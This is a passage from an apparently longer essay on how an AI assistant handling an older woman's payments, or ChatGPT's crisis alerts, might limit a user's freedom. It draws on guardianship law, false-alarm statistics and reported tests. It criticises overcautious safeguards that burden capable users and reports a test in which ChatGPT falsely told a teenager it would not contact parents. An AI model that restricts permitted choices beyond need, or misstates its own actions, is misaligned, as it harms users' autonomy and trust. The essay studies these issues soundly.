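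Using the formula alone could allow hard paternalism. The probability *p* is the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the chance that Ida could not deal with a real one. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of fraud but thinks there is only a 20% chance that Ida would fail to handle it after a warning. Then *p* is 18%. If the possible loss were large enough to lower the threshold to 5%, the formula would let the assistant overrule her even though she is probably capable of making the decision.

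Pugh rejects an account of capacity that relies on how harmful an error would be, and holds that respect for a person's autonomous choice takes priority over their interests. A mandate can preserve that priority by setting a separate minimum for the second finding. The assistant could use the formula alone to decide whether to warn Ida or briefly hold a payment to ask her a question. To overrule her answer, it would also need strong evidence that she could not make this decision, no matter how much money was involved.

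Somebody also has to choose *b* and *c* by judging what matters in Ida's life. A company afraid of lawsuits will tend to exaggerate the benefit of stepping in. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorize to help them act on their own deeper goals from goals that somebody else imposes on them. Ida could tell the assistant in advance that she would rather lose $500 to a thief than have it question every gift to her family. The assistant would then have to treat a false alarm as more harmful, which would raise the threshold for acting.

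### Rare dangers and false alarms

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. A hypothetical service has one million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are in serious danger. Its detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people in danger, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged. A human reviewer then checks each alarm, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

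| | Users | Detector flags | Reviewer confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| Not in danger | 998,500 | 9,985 | 499 |
| Share of alarms that are right | | 12% | 71% |

False alarms outnumber true ones by more than seven to one because the detector wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not in danger, and that group is very large. An alarm that is right 12% of the time passes the 5% threshold for a warning but falls far short of the 50% threshold. After the review, an alarm passes the 50% threshold but not the 75% one. However, the reviewer wrongly dismisses 135 people who were in danger, on top of the 150 the detector missed.

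The improvement to 71% depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the detector. A reviewer who reads the same few sentences out of context may take the same dark joke seriously. If the reviewer confirmed 30% of the false alarms instead of 5%, only 29% of the confirmed alarms would be right. In Ida's case, an independent review would mean phoning her, since rereading Paul's message would repeat the detector's work.

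OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This figure doesn't count people who are in danger but show no such indicators. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's data, that more than a million users discuss suicide and self-harm each week.

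This rate is based on what people typed, as classified by OpenAI's own methods. It leaves out people who were in danger but never mentioned it, and it may include people who were writing a novel. It also doesn't establish how many of the people counted later harmed themselves. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods and users changed, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on the rate of such a rare event. It also acknowledged the problem shown in the table, that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations, just as a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

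The 90% and 99% above are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity with the estimate. OpenAI did report that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT response was desirable. Judging a response is a different task from judging whether its reader is in danger, but the clinicians' disagreement is a reason not to assume that human reviewers will be nearly perfect.

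Missed cases give designers a reason to make detectors more sensitive. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that content had slipped past its safeguards, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Making a given detector more sensitive normally also adds false alarms. That may be worthwhile if an alarm leads to a kinder reply and a crisis line number, but not if it brings a police officer to the door.

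### What happened in schools

Thousands of American school districts already use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. In an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reported that Gaggle alerted the district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

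More than a third of the alerts therefore deserved a teacher's attention, which is better than the 12% in the example above. But the two figures measure different things, because an alert can deserve attention when no one is in serious danger. The Lawrence figures also do not show how many students in trouble the software missed. Lurye notes that the companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only if a school keeps its own count.

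Some of the mistakes were clearly triggered by words. One Lawrence student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the phrase "mental health". Elsewhere, school monitoring flagged students for visiting pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. Gaggle also wrongly detected nudity in pictures from a Lawrence photography class and deleted them from students' accounts before anyone had looked at them. The students could prove the mistake only because some of them had kept copies.

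The schools defend the software by saying that it also finds real emergencies. Lawrence officials credited it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and the district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. If a counselor spoke privately with each flagged student, the district could reasonably accept two false alarms for every real concern.

Whether a detector's error rate is acceptable depends on what people do with its alarms. In Tennessee, classmates teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass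 violence to the police immediately. The alert justified asking the girl what she meant, but not a night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended and that the joke should have been "a teachable moment".

Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember the experience as traumatic. The hospitalization count only records what the authorities did, so it cannot show how many of the 72 children were in danger.

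The threshold formula also leaves out harm to students whom the software never flags. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* describes a lawsuit in which students accused the district of searching everyone's expression without suspecting anyone. A student who stops writing about her depression because the school might read it has lost something, but she would not appear in a count of false alarms. A designer has to weigh this harm once, before turning the detector on, in addition to setting a threshold for each alarm.

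### Judging the situation or the group

A system can reduce false alarms by watching only the people most likely to need help, such as children and the very old. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argued in *Situating Vulnerability* that belonging to such a group should not be what triggers protection. They were writing about chatbots that talk like caring companions, but their argument also applies to an assistant that can put a payment on hold.

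One objection to listing vulnerable groups is that the list never ends and its categories overlap. If a 78-year-old widow with heart failure lives alone, a system could apply the rules for the old, the ill, the bereaved or the isolated. If it applies the strictest rule, every misfortune takes away more of her freedom, and if it applies whichever rule comes up first, the choice is arbitrary. The list also misses a healthy 45-year-old in the week after a divorce. Labeling someone fragile also gives a system an excuse to ignore what that person says they need.

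Xu and colleagues would have the system judge the *vulnerability situation* instead. This combines the user's condition, the topic of the conversation, the pattern of the relationship, and the setting, including whether the system remembers past conversations and whether a human oversees it. They describe five recurring situations, which respectively threaten a person's physical safety, emotional stability, beliefs, control over decisions, and relationships with other people. A secret and urgent request for money threatens Ida's control over her decision just as it would threaten a 40-year-old accountant's, so a system that judges the situation would treat them alike.

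Four rules limit what the system may do with its judgment. It should infer only what its response requires, so it can question the payment without deciding whether Ida has dementia. It should discard each assessment when the situation ends and keep no lasting classification of her. She must be able to change what happens by disagreeing. Finally, the system's response should be proportionate to the danger, and it should prefer steps it can reverse.

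The rule against lasting classification is hard to follow because a system that remembered nothing from earlier conversations would miss patterns that develop over time. Three requests for money in a month are a stronger warning sign than one, and Xu and colleagues themselves say that unhealthy attachment to a chatbot becomes visible only across many conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise called "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier warning signs from one conversation into another. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy,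 so some contained errors, which could affect later conversations.

If a note says that Ida received a message from Paul's number on Tuesday asking for money, she can confirm or correct it. A note that she is easy to defraud judges her instead of recording an event, and it would make her next payment look suspicious before anyone had asked for it.

Xu and colleagues make an exception for minors. A child may learn what a relationship is supposed to be like from thousands of ordinary conversations, before being able to question the lesson. No single conversation looks dangerous, so the child's age is the only warning available to the system. Xu and colleagues therefore let group membership raise the level of protection before there is any other evidence (a *prior*), but not trigger protection by itself (a *gate*).

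In this case the distinction nearly disappears. If a system gives a 15-year-old extra protection when nothing in the conversation suggests a problem, her age alone has triggered it. The system also has to remember her age between conversations, which is a lasting classification.

A prior can have a large effect on adults too. If the rate of danger in some group were 1.5% instead of 0.15%, the detector in the example above would be right about 58% of the people it flagged, up from 12%. The same words would then justify a much stronger step against a member of that group than against anyone else. That difference would be statistically sound if the higher rate were real, but it would do little to protect an innocent member of the group from the label that Xu and colleagues want to avoid.

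Their reason for the exception also applies to adults. A conversation may not reveal that an older man's judgment is slowly declining, or that a woman's husband is dictating her messages. If hidden risk were enough to justify protecting people by group, the list of vulnerable groups would start growing again.

A better reason for treating minors differently is that the starting assumption about them is different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism toward a child, and on those who favor it toward an adult of sound mind. Nobody has to infer a minor's age from her behavior, either, and she stops being a minor on a known date. None of this applies to Ida. Turning 80 did not prove anything about her judgment, and she will not age out of the classification as a minor does.

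Even for minors, the exception justifies only protections that suit the whole age group, such as preventing a chatbot from playing a teenager's girlfriend. Before a system calls a 15-year-old's parents, it still needs evidence about her in particular, because her age alone is not evidence that she is in danger now.

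## Choosing the least restrictive step that works

Once the evidence justifies acting, the assistant still has to choose a step. The standard in guardianship law is the *least restrictive alternative*, the step that meets the person's need while taking away the least freedom. American judges first applied the idea to people confined in mental hospitals.

### From hospital wards to guardianship

In September 1962 a police officer found Catherine Lake, who was 60, wandering in Washington, DC. Doctors diagnosed a brain disease associated with aging, and a court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a mental hospital with about 8,000 patients. A psychiatrist later testified that she wandered, but was no danger to others and would not hurt herself on purpose. She had once left the hospital for about 32 hours and come back with a minor injury. The psychiatrist did not object to her living in a nursing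 home or any other place with supervision.

In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit voted five to four to send Lake's case back to the trial judge. The majority held that people confined only for their own safety should not lose more liberty than their protection requires. It suggested visiting nurses, day care, foster care, welfare payments toward private care, or an identity card so that police could take her home. The government had to help look for these alternatives because Lake could not find out what existed. The ruling rested on a new local statute that let judges order other courses of treatment, but according to Kohn and English, other courts soon followed the ruling.

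The ruling did not lead to Lake's release. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that she needed constant supervision, which ruled out the identity card, day care and help from neighbors. One institution could not stop its residents from leaving, and public funds would not cover a nursing home with enough supervision. The judge left Lake where she was, and by then she had been confined for four and a half years.

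The way the judge described Lake's need largely decided the case. He said she needed "constant supervision," which is roughly what a closed ward provides, so only something like a closed ward could meet that need. If he had asked how to keep her from getting hurt when she wandered, he would have had to estimate how far an identification card and a day center would reduce the danger. The hospital was also the least restrictive place available partly because nobody had paid for a better one. Similarly, a protective product that can only block a payment or do nothing lacks a milder option, and its developer is the one who can add it, as the government was in Lake's case.

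In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man whom Florida had kept in a state hospital for nearly 15 years despite his repeated demands for release. According to Ballotpedia's *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, the justices held unanimously that a state may not confine someone "without more" if that person is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with willing helpers. The ruling limits when a state may confine people, but it does not require the state to choose the least restrictive step that works. The Court has not adopted that requirement for commitment, although most states now make officials consider alternatives first.

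Reformers argued that guardianship takes away similar rights and should follow the same principle. States began passing limited guardianship laws in 1976. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, added limited guardianship to its model in 1982 and strengthened the preference for it in 1997. Washington followed the 2017 version, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act. That version bars a judge from appointing any guardian, even a limited one, if something less restrictive would meet the person's needs.

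### Three versions of the rule

The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reprints the uniform act with its official comments. The act ties a guardian's powers to the person's "demonstrated needs and limitations", and according to the comments, most guardianships should therefore be limited.

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies to more people but requires less of them. Under section 1(6), anyone who acts or decides for an adult who lacks capacity must first consider whether a less restrictive way would achieve the purpose "as effectively", but the section doesn't require them to choose it. Because the rule applies to a daughter or a care worker as well as to a judge, it is a closer match for an assistant in someone's home.

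The words "as effectively" also set a different standard from the American one. If blocking a payment prevents 99 frauds in 100 and delaying it prevents 95, the delay is not as effective, but it may still meet the person's need, which is what the uniform act requires. A designer who compares every step with the most effective one will usually choose that one.

Article 12(4) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires measures that affect a person's right to make legal decisions to respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of conflicts of interest, fit the person's circumstances, last for the shortest time possible, and undergo regular independent review. The time limit matters for software because a mild restriction left in place indefinitely can take away more freedom than a severe one lasting a few hours.

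### The test in order

A designer can turn the rule into four steps:

1. Name the need as a harm to avoid, without naming a remedy.
2. List the supports that would take away none of the person's rights.
3. Ask whether each support, alone or with others, would meet the need.
4. If none would, take a power no wider than the need and no longer than it lasts.

For Ida, the need might be to avoid losing $3,000 to a stranger posing as Paul. If the designer instead wrote the need as "Ida must not make risky payments", only control over her account would meet it. Supports for the narrower need include explaining how strangers take over phone numbers and offering a call to Paul on a different line. If she makes the call and Paul answers, the assistant has met the need and has no reason to take any power.

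The uniform act gives courts a practical way to find the supports. According to Kohn and English, the investigator who visits the person must identify which tasks the person can manage now, which they could manage with more help, including technology, and which they cannot manage. Ida may be able to pay her regular bills alone and check a strange request if someone dials the number for her, but an assistant that records only her mistakes would miss both abilities.

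Anyone asking for a guardianship must also state which alternatives they have considered or tried and why those would not be enough. An assistant could record the same information before it takes on a power. For example, if it writes that a warning would not be enough because Ida has ignored two, a reviewer can check whether she ignored them or read them and disagreed.

The last step excludes powers that the person might need later, which the uniform act forbids judges to grant in advance. A judge's sincere belief that broader powers would be good for the person is not enough to justify granting them. Judges may understandably want to grant them early, since a family given a narrow order may soon have to return to court for a wider one.

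That reason is much weaker for software, where changing a permission does not take a new hearing. Suppose Ida's doctor tells her she has early dementia. The assistant may offer more reminders, but it should not start blocking payments now just because she will probably need that in three years. While she has capacity, Ida can decide which powers the assistant should gain later and what evidence should trigger them. The rule prevents other people from using her future condition as a reason to restrict her today.

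### A ladder for an assistant

An assistant that handles Ida's payments could have six kinds of step available.

| Step | What the assistant does | What it takes from Ida |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explains that the message resembles a known fraud | A moment's attention |
| Slow down | Holds the payment for a day, then sends it unless she cancels | Time |
| Ask | Sends the payment only after she answers a question about it | Time and some privacy |
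| Involve someone she chose | Asks a person she named in advance to talk it over with her | Privacy |
| Block one act | Refuses this payment | This decision |
| Block a class of acts | Refuses all payments to Paul, or to anyone new | Decisions she has not yet had to make |

The largest increase in restriction comes when the assistant blocks the payment, because it then makes the decision instead of Ida. Before that step, Ida still decides whether to pay, although a delay can take that choice away from her if Paul's deadline is real.

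The nearest legal equivalent to blocking one act is a protective arrangement, which under the uniform act can also keep a particular abuser away from the person. Kohn and English explain that a judge must find that the person meets the incapacity standard for guardianship before ordering one. The person also gets a lawyer, a hearing and a visit from an investigator. The drafters evidently thought that a power over a single decision could still do harm, and designers should assume the same.

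The assistant can take a stronger step without first trying every milder one. If a payment will leave Ida's account in ten minutes, the assistant can hold it immediately, as long as it has reason to think a warning alone would fail. It should also block no more than the evidence supports. Suspicion about one unfamiliar bank account might justify refusing payments to that account, but not every payment to Paul.

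The order of the steps is debatable. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship and Protective Proceedings* defines a less restrictive alternative as one that "restricts fewer rights" than appointing a guardian or conservator would. Counting rights works for comparing an alternative with a guardian who takes most of them, but it does not show whether Ida would rather lose a day or some privacy. She might prefer a refused payment to a conversation with Helen about Paul. Boyer and Morgan, in *Maximizing Autonomy and Ensuring Accountability*, quote a New York statute that requires help to take account of the person's wishes, preferences and desires. An assistant could do this by letting Ida rank the steps herself before anything goes wrong.

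### Setting the limit on remaining risk

The test can be written as a constrained choice. Let *R*(*a*) be the amount of freedom that step *a* takes from Ida, and let *q*(*a*) be the remaining risk, meaning the probability that the harm happens anyway after the step. Let *L* be the highest remaining risk that the mandate accepts. The assistant should then

choose the step *a* with the smallest *R*(*a*), subject to *q*(*a*) ≤ *L*.

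Suppose the assistant suspects that a stranger is using Paul's number. The figures below are invented. The total block leaves some risk because Ida could still pay another way, such as with gift cards.

| Step | Remaining risk | Expected loss on $3,000 | Expected loss on $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 12% | $360 | $3,600 |
| One-day delay | 5% | $150 | $1,500 |
| Total block | 1% | $30 | $300 |

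With a limit of 5%, the assistant chooses the delay, since the warning leaves too much risk and the block restricts more freedom than necessary. With a limit of 1%, it chooses the block, and with a limit of 12%, the warning is enough. The evidence about Ida and Paul is the same in all three cases, so whoever sets the limit decides how far the assistant may intervene. A company that set a very low limit could block nearly everything and still truthfully advertise that its product "always uses the least restrictive effective step".

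If the limit is below 1%, none of these steps qualifies, and the designer will be tempted to add a stronger one, such as taking over the account. An instruction to "keep Ida safe" could have this effect because it seems to set the limit at zero.

A percentage also ignores the size of the loss. The mandate could instead limit the expected loss to, say, $400. A warning would then be enough for the $3,000 payment, but the $30,000 payment would require the block. This seems a reasonable measure of danger, but the assistant still isn't allowed to overrule Ida without strong evidence that she can't make this decision. If it lacks that evidence, it has to use the delay, even though the expected loss of $1,500 is over the limit.

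Judge J. Skelly Wright of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit took a similar position in Lake's case. He agreed with the majority but went further, writing that, on the evidence presented, she could not be confined full-time against her will. The majority had left open what should happen if the search found no alternative. Without a limit like Wright's, the least restrictive step can be as severe as the hospital, as it was for Lake.

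The formula also reacts too sharply to small errors. If the true risk after a delay is 5.5%, a 5% limit makes the assistant choose a total block instead, though the risk is only half a percentage point over the limit, or $15 of expected loss on a $3,000 payment. A designer can catch this by checking how much more loss the stronger step prevents. Here, the block reduces Ida's expected loss by $120 more than the delay does. If she wouldn't give up control of her account for $120, the limit is probably too strict for her.

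A company worried about lawsuits might still choose 1%, and so might Helen. Ida has the best claim to choose, because the money and the freedom are hers. If she can't, whoever chooses for her should at least have to state the limit as a number and defend it.

### What users with cognitive impairment reported

Disability advocates use the phrase *dignity of risk* for the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and accept reasonable risks. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how safeguards in AI systems affect those choices. Their study covered 45 older adults with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). They interviewed 31 directly and learned about the other 14 from doctors and relatives. The participants used AI for medical questions, memory exercises, health management and company.

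The researchers identified five kinds of safeguard. Some limited what the AI would say; one system, for instance, told a man who felt dizzy to contact a doctor. Some brought another person into the decision. Some kept the user thinking, as when an app helped a man work out where he had left his medicine instead of telling him. Others interrupted long conversations to keep users from becoming too attached. The last kind disclosed risks, such as recording, and offered controls, which relatives often operated.

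Meng and colleagues classify the safeguard of keeping the user thinking as *enabling* because it helps people take part in their own decisions. They classify the other four safeguards as *protective* because they reduce danger by restricting the AI or giving someone else a say. This distinction resembles the one between supports and powers in guardianship law, but a protective safeguard does not necessarily take away a right. For example, if a chatbot declines to diagnose dizziness, its user is still free to ask a doctor.

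Almost all participants with mild impairment described some conflict between safety and their independence. One 60-year-old man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan. Another man resented being told to consult his family about things he could decide himself. A woman said the safeguards had turned tasks she could already do into long procedures involving other people. Even enabling safeguards could become a burden. The man with the reminder stopped wanting to use an app that kept asking him questions when he was tired. Asking Ida one question about a $3,000 payment is a mild step, but if the assistant asks about every payment, she may give up and let Helen handle the account.

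Complaints were much rarer in the accounts of people with severe impairment, but this is weak evidence that strong safeguards suit them, because none of them spoke for themselves. All 31 direct interviews were with people whose impairment was mild or moderate. One caregiver said that a woman did whatever she was told and showed no sign of minding. Meng and colleagues offer several explanations for why complaints were rarer. People with severe impairment used the systems less, expected less from them, and often had a caregiver pressing the buttons. They may also have been less able to recognize a restriction or object to it.

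A company that judges its safeguards by the number of complaints could therefore mistake a user's decline for satisfaction. The study can't show whether the safeguards' benefits outweighed their drawbacks, because it did not measure how much harm they prevented. It also relied on single interviews and people's memories of using the systems. It gives stronger evidence that the same safeguard can help one person and humiliate another.

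Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting safeguards to the user, for example by relaxing oversight when someone consistently shows good judgment in less important decisions. That would be an improvement on the face scan, but it would require someone like Ida to earn her freedom by performing well, whereas the uniform act requires a demonstrated need before any restriction. Meng and colleagues' suggestion that users should be able to mark decisions as within their own competence fits this rule better.

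### Whether anyone should decide for another adult

The least restrictive alternative still allows somebody to overrule the person if nothing milder works. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, rejects this. In its first general comment, in 2014, the committee interpreted Article 12 as requiring governments to abolish *substitute decision-making*, in which someone else makes a person's decisions according to that person's supposed best interests. Under this interpretation, governments must replace it with support, and offering support while keeping guardianship as a last resort is not enough.

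The committee's main reason is equality. Adults without disabilities may make reckless investments or marry badly without losing the right to decide, so in its view no one should lose that right because of a disability. Experience with guardianship also gives the committee a practical argument. American courts seem to have kept ordering full guardianships long after legislatures told them to prefer limited ones, so a measure allowed only as a last resort may soon be used more widely.

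Some governments disagreed with this reading before the committee published it. When Canada ratified the convention, it reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making with safeguards, and Australia declared that the convention allows substitute decision-making as a last resort. The wording of Article 12(4) partly backs their view. It requires measures to be proportional and as short as possible, which makes obvious sense if some measures restrict people, though the committee applies these requirements to measures that support them.

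A harder case is a person who cannot express a decision even with help, such as someone in a coma. The committee says others should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. The interpreter is still making the decision, as critics can point out, but the change of standard matters, just as a guardian using substituted judgment may decide differently from one judging best interests.

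Support also can't settle a conflict between two things the person wants. Suppose Ida told the assistant in January never to send money to anyone who asked her to keep it secret, and tonight she insists on paying Paul. The assistant has to override one of these instructions. If she understands the risk tonight, the soft view favors letting her change her mind. If she is too frightened or confused to understand it, the January instruction is better evidence of what she wants, and following it is easier to defend than following a rule the company wrote.

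Most steps on the ladder avoid this dispute because warnings, questions and help from someone Ida chose leave the decision with her. A bank can also delay every customer's first large payment to a new account without singling out people with disabilities. The dispute is over whether the assistant may refuse a payment Ida still wants to make if she never authorized it to refuse. The committee thinks it should not have that power, while those who disagree think it might, but only as a last resort.

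## Telling someone else that the user is in danger

If the assistant asks Helen, the daughter Ida chose as her contact, to talk to Ida about Paul's message, Ida still decides whether to pay. The milder steps on the ladder involve only Ida, but this one tells Helen about the message, and that can't be undone. Helen may then phone Paul, the bank or the police without asking her mother.

A mandate to "alert someone" is therefore too vague, because the possible recipients have very different powers over the user.

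| Recipient | Who picks the recipient | What the recipient can do | How an alert could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contact the user named | The user | Call, visit or find help | The contact may be the one causing the harm |
| A parent | The family, when a parent and teenager link accounts | Question the teenager, restrict them or take them to a doctor | The parent may be abusive |
| The police | The company | Come to the door, detain the user or make an arrest | Armed officers may frighten or hurt someone in distress |

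ChatGPT's alerts mainly cover suicide and self-harm rather than fraud. The case for telling someone else is strongest for suicide and self-harm because the user could die.

### A contact the user chose

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature for adults in May 2026. It works in six steps:

1. The user opens the settings and names one other adult.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Otherwise the feature stays off.
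3. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. If they flag one, ChatGPT shows the user a notice that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
5. Trained staff review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message giving the general reason and asking them to check in. It contains no part of the chat.

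The user can change or remove the contact, and the contact can leave, at any time. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a later help page, narrows the subject from self-harm to suicide. It also rules out human review of the conversation and any message to the contact unless the user has received the notice.

Most of this arrangement fits a limited mandate. The user knows who might hear about them, what that person would learn and which kind of danger would prompt the message. A person checks what the software flags before anyone else learns of it. The contact cannot read the chats or control the account, so an alert does not give a friend a guardian's authority over the user.

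A weakness of the mandate is that the permission doesn't expire. A woman who names her boyfriend in June may have left him by December, but he remains her contact until one of them changes the setting. OpenAI could ask her once a year whether he is still the right person. She also has no obvious way to correct a mistake. Reviewers read what she wrote, but the process doesn't include asking her about it. If she was drafting a scene for a novel, one question could reveal that before her contact gets a frightening text message.

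The user agrees to one recipient, but that contact may pass the alert on to others. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks the contact to listen, to ask plainly about suicide if they are worried, and to help the person find support. It tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. But it suggests trying someone else the person trusts if they cannot reach the person, and it tells them to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The decision to involve the police then belongs to someone who knows the user, which is probably better than leaving it to a reviewer who has read one conversation.

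The feature does nothing for people who never set it up. In September 2026 NPR checked how ChatGPT tells people about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. ChatGPT didn't offer it to a colleague who opened a new account either, and when she asked about it, the voice version replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. NPR checked with only a handful of people, so its report can't show how many users know about the feature. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

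Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People in her focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts and used chatbots, had asked for this kind of option so that they could name someone while they were thinking clearly.

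Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone. People seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who believes this has little reason to name a friend as a contact. Lockman also pointed out that a trained clinician helps a patient work out whom to choose, which a settings page cannot do.

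The feature may therefore reach people who already have support more easily than people who are hiding that they are in danger. OpenAI could reach more of the second group by picking a contact from the user's email or phone, but the alert would be harder to defend without the user's consent. A better first step is to ask every adult once, when they open an account, to name a contact, and to accept a refusal.

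A user who consents to alerts may still choose the wrong person to receive them. If Ida's assistant had a similar feature for fraud, she might well name Paul as her contact, because he calls often and is good with phones. The assistant would then report a suspicious message from Paul's number to Paul. This is the quickest way to check the message if he is honest, but it warns him if he is not. Ida should be able to name a second person in advance for cases that involve the first.

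### A parent who receives no alert

If a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 have linked their accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent when its systems and reviewers detect that the teenager may be in acute distress. The teenager chooses whether to link accounts and can unlink them at any time. OpenAI conceded that it would sometimes raise false alarms but thought this better than staying silent, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

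In October 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute within the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported that no parent's account received an alert when testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers were assessing the teen version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in August. They opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each one to a parent's account. They played four characters aged 13 to 17, each in a crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures.

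The institute also ran its standard set of mental health prompts over several weeks on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Test | Prompts | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts to the parent | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
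| After the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on those topics |

Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation that triggered it, so a parent could not tell from the alert whether the conversation happened last night or last week. Neither alert was repeated when the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

Treating two alerts for 450 prompts as a failure rate of more than 99% would overstate the failures, because many of the prompts did not describe a crisis and one alert could reasonably cover a series of messages on the same subject. The psychiatrists had also judged whether a reply should include a crisis resource, which is a lower standard than whether someone should tell the teenager's parents. The new accounts are stronger evidence of failure, since one good alert for each would have been enough and none arrived.

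OpenAI disputed that part of the test. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. The company said it uses that time to check the parent's identity, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). A spokesperson asked readers to imagine connecting a teenager to the wrong parent "or even worse, a bad actor". OpenAI said it has committed to notifying parents in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

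The delay explains some of the missing alerts, since some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours. Others had been linked for longer and still produced none. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a long history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new accounts were free, so the test can't fully separate the effect of history from that of payment. Either way, a parent may not be alerted when a teenager mentions suicide for the first time on a recently linked account. The institute said that some mental health apps made for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

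The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute receives funding from industry, including makers of some products it rates. An industry critic or OpenAI might suspect that the institute has a message to promote, but any financial pressure could also favor the companies. The institute showed OpenAI a draft and corrected factual errors before publication.

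The testers also found that ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked and had alerts turned on. This is worse than giving no notice, because a teenager may disclose more after such a promise. Discovering that it was false is likely to make them less willing to confide in the next adult who offers confidentiality.

ChatGPT did better at a milder step, encouraging the teenager to tell someone. The institute compared replies to 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. After the launch, 94% encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, up from 87%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. When a teenager tells an aunt or a school nurse, they choose the adult and the words, and nobody has contacted that adult without their knowledge.

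That choice could be vital for one of the four characters, Amara, a 14-year-old whose mother is dead and who lives with her abusive father. In one test message, the writer warned that their father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted a missing alert as a failure in every case, but for a girl like Amara, alerting the linked parent might have been the more dangerous mistake. Checking the father's identity would not prevent it, because he is her father.

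A system could withhold the alert to parents when a teenager describes abuse at home, but some teenagers would then invent abuse to keep their parents out. If the system believes the lie and alerts no one, a teenager at risk gets no help. Sending the alert to a second adult, whom the teenager named when they linked the accounts, makes it safer to believe them.

### What a therapist's duty to warn covers

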